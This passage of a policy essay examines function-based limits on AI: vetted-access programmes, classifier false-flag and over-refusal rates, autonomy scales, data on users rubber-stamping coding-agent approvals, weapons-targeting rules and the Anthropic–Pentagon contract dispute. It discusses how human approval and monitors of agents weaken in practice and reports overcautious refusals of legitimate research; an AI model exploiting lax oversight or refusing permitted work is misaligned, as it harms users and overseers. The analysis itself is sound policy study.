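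Filters work better when what they block is common. Anderljung and Hazell mention an estimate, by researchers at Microsoft and Google, that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it. A developer can get a similar advantage by choosing narrow categories in which most requests are malicious. An earlier version of Anthropic's security rules, for example, defined "prohibited use" as activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and blocked them with no exemption through its ordinary application process. "High risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, was also blocked by default, but defenders could apply for an exemption. A function-based limit can work for ransomware because the work itself is good evidence of the aim, so Premise 3 is mostly false there.

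Developers can also judge accounts instead of single requests. Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating users who repeatedly produce suspicious output. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious and makes only forbidden requests. If the classifier's errors were independent, and it flagged both of a user's first two requests, the probability that the user is malicious would be about 1% after the first flag and about 50% after the second. But a virologist asks about viruses all day, so the errors are not independent, and the classifier may make the same mistake every time. For honest professionals in dual-use fields, closer monitoring could just produce more wrong flags, so the developer needs information from outside the conversation.

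### Sorting by user

AI companies have begun to ask who is making the request. A 2024 expert survey by Uuk and colleagues had already described bans on high-stakes applications as requiring know-your-customer procedures, in which a provider checks who its clients are. OpenAI calls its Trusted Access for Cyber an "identity and trust-based framework", and defenders it has vetted get fewer refusals from its classifiers.

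Vetting is attractive because it can prevent most wrongful blocks. Suppose that it exempts the users behind 90% of the wrongly flagged requests in the example, but also mistakenly exempts an attacker who makes one of the 99 forbidden requests. Wrongful blocks fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, and about 9% of the remaining flags are right. However, one more forbidden request gets through, and the attacker who made it now has a less restricted model.

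OpenAI's cyber programme grew quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported its expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers in October 2026.

| Tier | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
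|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams and individuals, such as independent researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, validating flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with offensive testing teams, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
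| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying individually | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government-issued identity document and describe the work. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a credential in its own name, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or a longer set of documents, including proof that it has two certified testers. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

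Access for biologists began more narrowly, with OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers. In April 2026, the company offered a specialised model to selected enterprise customers that were working to improve human health and had strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models. Applicants need a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, and approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

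Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, approved scientists get Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research, while the public version, Fable 5.1, passes questions about life-sciences research and development to a less capable model.

Some task-based rules still apply to vetted users. Anthropic forbids users in every tier from carrying out extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. OpenAI prohibits its trusted users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorisation.

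### How many refusals are wrongful

The companies' figures are mostly percentage reductions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. The drop was mainly in health and educational questions, such as interpreting laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

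Anthropic said that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer security interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the earlier safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from defenders.

A large reduction in wrongful flags can also leave most flags wrong. If the classifier in the example made 85% fewer, it would still stop about 1,500 legitimate requests along with the 99 forbidden ones, and only about 6% of its flags would be right.

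Refusal rates on a fixed set of questions are easier to compare, but they count wrongful and justified refusals together. Noever and McKee gave four models, all now old, about 500 scientific prompts, mostly about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73%, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and a Mistral model none. Some of the prompts asked how to make a drug more potent, so the right rate was presumably neither 0% nor 73%. The spread suggests that developers relied largely on their own judgement to decide what their models should refuse.

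Vetting reduces wrongful refusals only for people who can get through it. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher complained that the safeguards interrupted ordinary work such as debugging code and summarising results. The researcher added that trusted access seemed hard to get for individuals or outside the United States. A participant in another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, wrote that small university laboratories often cannot get enterprise accounts for administrative or funding reasons. Forum complaints are weak evidence of how common these problems are, but the published rules do favour organisations, since individuals cannot apply for Anthropic's two higher cyber tiers or for Daybreak Red.

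### What vetting leaves to trust

Vetting doesn't refute premise 3. The work may still not reveal the function, so vetters look for evidence in the user's identity, employer and authority over the systems involved. This evidence is about the person or organisation in general, and a credible organisation can still have a bad project or a bad employee.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*; see also CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This is not proof of a weapons programme, but the cases make it hard to treat scientific training as a sign of safe intent. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.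 Such a state could give its researchers real laboratories, real qualifications and a plausible public-health project.

The companies also rely on applicants for much of the information they check. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required security controls, such as background checks for Red Team Access. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows, and it makes customers responsible for staying within their approved scope. A tester with permission to examine one server could point the model at the server next to it, and the request could look the same. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

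The companies rely on monitoring and penalties for the rest. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI requires biology customers to report unauthorised access or misuse within 24 hours, and to cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. In Anderljung and Hazell's scheme, this moves part of the work of preventing misuse from the start of the Misuse Chain to the end, when more is known. Monitoring and penalties should deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but they are unlikely to deter a government, and in biology a penalty after the harm may come much too late.

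Selecting users also gives the companies a say in who can defend themselves. Axios observes that advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and that it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic planned to include international partners, but a hospital network abroad with a legitimate need might still have to wait.

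All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. Anderljung and Hazell note that people could run early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on their own computers and disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

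## Autonomy levels and the functions they assume

An enforcer who can't tell an attack from an audit by looking at the work can still require a person to approve the work as it goes along. Such a rule limits autonomy instead of function. To write one, a regulator needs a way to state how much autonomy a system has, and engineers and AI researchers have proposed several scales. The older scales assume that somebody knows what job the system is doing, which is reasonable for an autopilot but often wrong for a general-purpose model.

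### Scales for a known job

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each stage gets its own level of automation on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. An air traffic control system might collect and sort radar data at a high level and still leave the controller to decide which aircraft should turn. Some proposed rules for weapons similarly let a machine find a target but not decide to attack it.

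Parasuraman and colleagues call these stages "functions", meaning steps in handling information, whatever the work is for. The scheme therefore fits almost any job, but designers can't choose sensible levels without knowing the job. They have to consider how the automation will affect the person's attention and skill, how reliable it is, and how much harm a wrong action could do. A program that waits for approval before correcting a spelling mistake and one that waits before deleting a customer database are both at level 5 for acting.

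The automation levels that carmakers use cover only one job, the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment operation of a vehicle in traffic. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, points out that the dynamic driving task excludes strategic work, such as deciding where to go.

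A level also depends on who takes over when something goes wrong. Below Level 5, it applies only within an operational design domain, the conditions the designers had in mind. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the equivalent international standard, gives two examples. A Level 3 feature drives in heavy motorway traffic but needs a person to take over if it fails. A Level 4 feature drives within a marked-out city centre and handles its own failures. One car can have both, so SAE International assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the car.

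This works because a carmaker offers a short list of features and can test each one within its domain. Even a Level 5 car, which can drive anywhere a person could, performs only the function of driving. A company could define a feature of the coding agent in the same way, such as repairing failed tests in the billing program with no network connection. But an engineer could then have the agent work on the training code by typing one sentence, even though nobody had defined or tested that feature.

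### Scales for general systems

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023) with general systems in mind. They grade performance against skilled adults, so an "expert" system does at least as well as 90% of them. They treat generality separately, since a chess program can be superhuman at just one thing. A third scale, for autonomy, rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, describes a tool as automating mundane parts of a task that a person fully controls, while at the expert level of autonomy the AI drives the interaction and the person gives guidance. Morris and colleagues argue that better performance makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose whether to use them.

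*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its scheme around that choice. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. To show that the level is a design decision, the paper describes how one agent could work at each level with the same model, tools and request. The request is for a report on generative AI's economic impact in the United States.

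| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises on request | Plans and controls all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share | Edits the plan, takes over any part |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice | Comments, pauses the agent, asks for changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects, removes obstacles |
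| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the log, uses an emergency off-switch |

The two scales are easy to confuse because both use the term "consultant." It refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scheme, where it marks a fairly low level of autonomy, and to the user in Feng and colleagues' scheme, where it marks a higher one.

The example shows that capability doesn't determine autonomy, since the same agent can work at all five levels. It doesn't show whether a developer or user will keep a capable agent at a low level. Feng and colleagues' definition of a user also creates a problem for any rule meant to keep people involved. The user is whoever makes the request, which can be another AI, so an agent at level 4 could have an approver but no person supervising it.

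### Grading the coding agent

Suppose a company gives the coding agent a different degree of autonomy in each of its three jobs. The agent fixes the billing bug alone, but an engineer approves the finished repair and takes over if the agent gets stuck. For the server search, which the server's owner commissioned, an engineer plans the search and approves every command. On the training code, the agent plans and runs experiments overnight, and the engineer can only read the log or switch the agent off. The four schemes would grade these jobs roughly as follows, with the driving levels applied by analogy.

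| Scheme | Billing bug | Server search | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High until the repair goes live, then 5 | High for analysis, low for deciding, 5 for acting | Near 10 at every stage |
| SAE International | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert | Consultant | Agent |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The agent has no autonomy level of its own here. A regulator could assign it the highest level that any user can select, but that would put almost every general agent at the top of the scale, including one used only to correct comments.

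A single job may also involve more than one level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. An automated classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where the user kept control of execution. Parasuraman and colleagues' separate levels for deciding and acting partly capture this division between planning and execution, which a single grade would hide.

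*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes "justified delegation" instead of a single score. This is the largest class of tasks for which a particular set-up can be shown to be competent, stay within its authority, leave evidence of what it did and return to a safe state when something unexpected happens. This suits a general agent better, since the billing repair might qualify even if the server search does not. However, someone still has to define the class of tasks and notice when the agent leaves it, so the difficulty of recognising a function remains.

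### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose to make autonomy levels enforceable through certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, together with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could then use it to decide, for instance, whether to let the agent work with theirs.

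Testing the claim requires a new kind of evaluation, because ordinary benchmarks measure how well an agent performs alone. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it scores below a chosen threshold, a stand-in user approves or rejects its steps in the next round, then gives more help in each later round until the agent passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed.

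This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the coding agent scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, which puts it at level 3. If the developer swaps in a better model that scores 85% alone, the agent moves to level 5, though nobody has changed when it is supposed to ask. The test would detect that an agent always stops for approval, because the agent would make no progress without a user. But where approval is a setting, the certificate is of little use unless the developer locks that setting.

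The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses, and the certificate can lapse when the tools or environment change. Feng and colleagues propose that the developer renew it, with a faster procedure for minor updates. That seems workable for a customer-service agent with four tools. But an engineer can connect a coding agent to a new database in minutes, so the certificate would have to exclude such additions or expire constantly.

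A lower autonomy level isn't always much safer. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a level 4 agent that fails to do so only because it needs one simple approval. If a user will readily give that approval, the two pose similar risks. For the same reason, they criticize company policies that test whether a model can complete AI research or other long tasks unaided.

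### Whether users keep approving

A limit based on approval works only if people keep checking the work as models improve. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used whole Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual actions by customers' own agents, such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each of these actions for risk and autonomy. The customer data covered many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link the actions into sessions.

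Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted the agent more often. People with under 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but interruptions also rise when people attempt harder tasks, and anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was probably an unusual user from the start.

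It is harder to tell whether better models caused the change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause. But trust in a new model could build over weeks, which would also produce a smooth rise. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Most turns remained short, with the median for all users staying at around 45 seconds.

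People also supervised harder tasks less. A person can easily approve a one-line edit, but a server search may take hundreds of commands. In the customer data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, which included finding previously unknown software flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

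By August 2026, Anthropic had published newer figures on approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

A high approval rate could mean only that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran a test. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real engineers would, but the decline within a session suggests that they approved the command partly out of habit.

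Anthropic then stopped asking for approval of each action by default on most of its subscription plans. An automated classifier now checks actions, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the normal user is now an approver who is seldom asked to approve anything. Anthropic sells agents for long unattended work, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the rejected plans suggest that people do exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention.

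An agent's true level can therefore be higher than its settings indicate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice errors planted as a test. If their approvals are a formality, it moves the agent up a level. SAE International doesn't adjust its levels for cars in this way. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. That convention makes it clear who is responsible, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether anyone is watching.

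Data from OpenAI show people giving its coding agent, Codex, longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task. In a small sample of individual users, the share who gave Codex at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A long task can still include many approvals, so this is only indirect evidence about autonomy.

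The number of agents one person runs at once is more informative. In one week in June 2026, 63.9% of individual users never had two Codex agents working at the same time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Nearly 29% of the staff had five or more running at once at some point. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents worked for a total of about 71 hours a day, or roughly three agents around the clock, which is too much for anyone to read every command.

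Johnston and colleagues point out that if capability alone determined how people use models, groups with the same models would use them in similar ways. OpenAI's staff had unlimited use, training and colleagues to learn from. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on choices as well as capability. But the staff tended to choose less supervision of each agent, and other people may do the same once they have the same advantages.

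So capability probably does lead people to manually approve fewer actions, through trust and convenience, though none of these studies separates its effect from that of experience. An autonomy limit is more likely to hold if the person who finds it inconvenient can't switch it off. Companies can already enforce such limits to some extent, since administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for everyone in their organisation. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

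### Limiting combinations

Some proposals restrict autonomy only when it comes with other properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles describe a system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A driverless taxi has high autonomy but low generality, while a chatbot without tools has the reverse. The profiles don't forbid anything themselves, but a regulator could use them to write a rule for, say, systems that are high on all four scales, and leave the taxi to transport law.

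Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He sorts systems into tiers by how many of these properties they have. A system strong in none would face no special requirements, and one strong in a single property would face rules that depend on its risk and use. A system strong in two would need registration, outside audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low). The developer of a system strong in all three would also need a government's approval before training it. Aguirre would prohibit models above a set amount of computation until countries agreed to lift the ban.

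These tiers mostly remove the need to recognise which function a system is performing. The coding agent would be in a high tier even while fixing the billing program. Function still matters in the lower tiers because a narrow system can be dangerous too. The drug-discovery program that produced a list of toxins, for example, had little generality or autonomy.

Autonomy is the difficult property to define. If it means how a company has set up the agent, requiring approval for every command would move the agent down a tier, and changing one setting would move it back. If it means what the model could do without supervision, the tier is more durable, but it becomes a capability threshold that careful supervision by the company would not change. A regulator could use the model's capability to decide whether it may be trained and the company's setup to decide whether it may be deployed, which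 would at least put each question at a stage where someone can answer it.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests building bounded services instead of general agents. Each service does a defined task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited resources and time, and then stops. Drexler thought that a large collection of services could do anything a general agent could, partly because some of them would develop new services. No single service would need broad goals, and developers could use one service to check another.

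Drexler's collection of AI services is supposed to add up to general ability, so a rule for limiting AI that applies to each service separately would miss what the services can do together. The rule would also have to cover whoever or whatever connects them, which today could be a general-purpose model.

### Whether bounded tools can compete

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known case that such limits won't last. A tool that only gives advice is slower than an agent because a person has to act on the advice. An agent can also choose what information to gather and learn from the results of its actions, so it may eventually give better advice than the tool. Companies that use agents would then outcompete those that use only tools, and a country that banned agents would fall behind one that did not.

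Recent evidence mostly supports the economic part of this. Johnston and colleagues cite a comparison of two products from the AI company Perplexity on matched tasks. The more autonomous product did more of the work, finished sooner and led people to attempt more. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive already.

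Drexler replied that general agents would add little of value, because customers mostly want particular results and services could supply them. He was wrong about what companies would build, since the leading ones sell general models that work as agents. He was closer to right about what people want from them. Most turns in Claude Code are short, and users still make most of the decisions about what to do. But the agent they give a bounded job can do much more than that job requires, so this habit gives much less protection than Drexler's design would.

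People may also want to keep some of the work for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI agents in everyday life and at work, found that participants valued taking part in some activities for their own sake, apart from any concerns about trust or money. It recommends letting users choose which steps to approve and which to do themselves. This could keep people involved in tasks such as planning a holiday, but it is unlikely to restrain a company whose competitor runs its agents all night.

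Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, which would make the bounded alternative cheaper to insure. He also argues that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build a system it can't control. The liability proposal works within one legal system, but the argument about the race depends on rival governments sharing his view of the danger, and they may not.

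A limit is also less disruptive if it interrupts only a few actions. In Anthropic's customer data, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Requiring human approval for those alone would stop an agent about once in 125 actions, and people might read so few requests more carefully. But this would do little to limit the server search, because reading a program and listing its flaws changes nothing on the server. The agent could complete the list without needing approval.

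## Limits on which decisions a weapon may take by itself

Function-based limits on general-purpose models should work at least as well for weapons as for any other use. Most of the harm in war comes from firing, which is irreversible, so requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions should work better here than in the server search. A government can let a model recognise tanks and judge which of them matters most, and still forbid it to decide whether to fire. The government only has to keep a person between the model's output and the weapon, without removing any knowledge from the model.

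### Selecting and engaging

The best-known rule of this kind is Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship is semi-autonomous if a sailor picked that ship, even though nobody steers the missile in flight.

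The directive prohibits neither kind of weapon, though people often take it for a ban. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define which level is appropriate. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden barrage are exempt from this review because a person would react too slowly, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, so a coding agent could attack an enemy's server without review under it.

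The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026. It is department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it. Congress requires only that the department notify lawmakers of changes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines autonomous weapons by whether they perform the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets by themselves. It counts searching, identifying and tracking as parts of selection. This definition doesn't require intelligence, so the ICRC treats even a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. The ICRC is concerned that the person who activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict where, when and against what the rest may be used.

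A much narrower limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't binding and includes no means of verification. It also leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning and planning, even though a president with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack would depend heavily on the system that reported it.

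### A ranked list that a person approves in seconds

Suppose a military headquarters uses a general-purpose model to analyze intercepted messages, drone video and informants' reports. Every morning the model lists 100 suspected enemy positions, ranked by military value. An officer spends 20 seconds on each and approves 98 of them for attack.

An operator has selected every target, so the weapons that carry out the attacks are semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The directive's definition expressly allows such weapons to identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and prioritize selected targets. The model may not count as part of a weapon system, since a supply officer could also use it to read and rank reports about spare parts.

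Human review of targets chosen by AI may already be cursory in practice. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, often only to check that the target was a man. His anonymous sources put the program's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

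The officer in the example overruled the model only twice. This alone doesn't show that the model made the decisions, because if the list were perfect, the officer should approve all 100 entries. How many of the model's mistakes the officer catches matters more. If ten entries are wrong and both of the officer's rejections are among them, eight mistaken attacks go ahead.

Experiments suggest that people often defer to a machine even when they have reason not to. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation in which volunteers briefly saw images and decided whether they showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's coding experiment also approved the dangerous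 command. Holbrook's volunteers weren't soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so trained officers might do better.

Trained crews have made such errors too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

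An officer who approves a list remains responsible for it whether a human analyst or a model prepared it. A defender of the headquarters could add that commanders have always approved lists prepared by their staff, and that an officer who spends 20 seconds on an analyst's recommendation delegates just as much. But a shortage of analysts used to keep the lists short, and a commander could ask the analyst about a doubtful entry. Different analysts also make different mistakes, while a model may repeat the same mistake throughout the list.

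So the model can take over the function of selecting targets while the officer still formally makes the decision. How far this has happened depends on how many of the model's errors the officer catches, and neither the directive's definition nor the ICRC's definition measures that. A military could measure it by planting false targets in the list, just as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting errors for reviewers in finance. It could also set a minimum time for each review, but at five minutes a target the same list would take more than eight hours, which an army at war will be reluctant to accept.

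### When the supplier sets the limit

A company that sells a model can also forbid certain functions in its contract. Anthropic did this with the US military, and the resulting dispute is the clearest test so far of whether such a limit holds when the customer rejects it.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see the department's prompts. A monitor in the version of Claude for national security work gave each prompt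 a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required similar language in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

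Anthropic objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude couldn't yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to act lawfully would give Americans too little protection.

The department's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that, in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the department's objection is reasonable,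 because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to respond.

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes media reports that the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the department took action, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told it that the company did not object to that use.

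Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

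### Two rulings on the same refusal

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Congress passed the first law with hostile outsiders in mind, and it covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit this description, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, and that it should have had a chance to respond first. She stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

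There was little evidence of the supposed danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. On 4 March, just after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here". Government agencies also kept discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model.

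Supporters of the government thought the ruling missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier staying in a critical role while reserving control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

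The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) decided the other case on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's central finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from national security work.

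Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch. The majority replied that the department will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. The majority found that the department did not have to try a narrower measure, since that would have required "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by the department's main contractors.

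Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Bot Mutiny reports that she did not think it was meant to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

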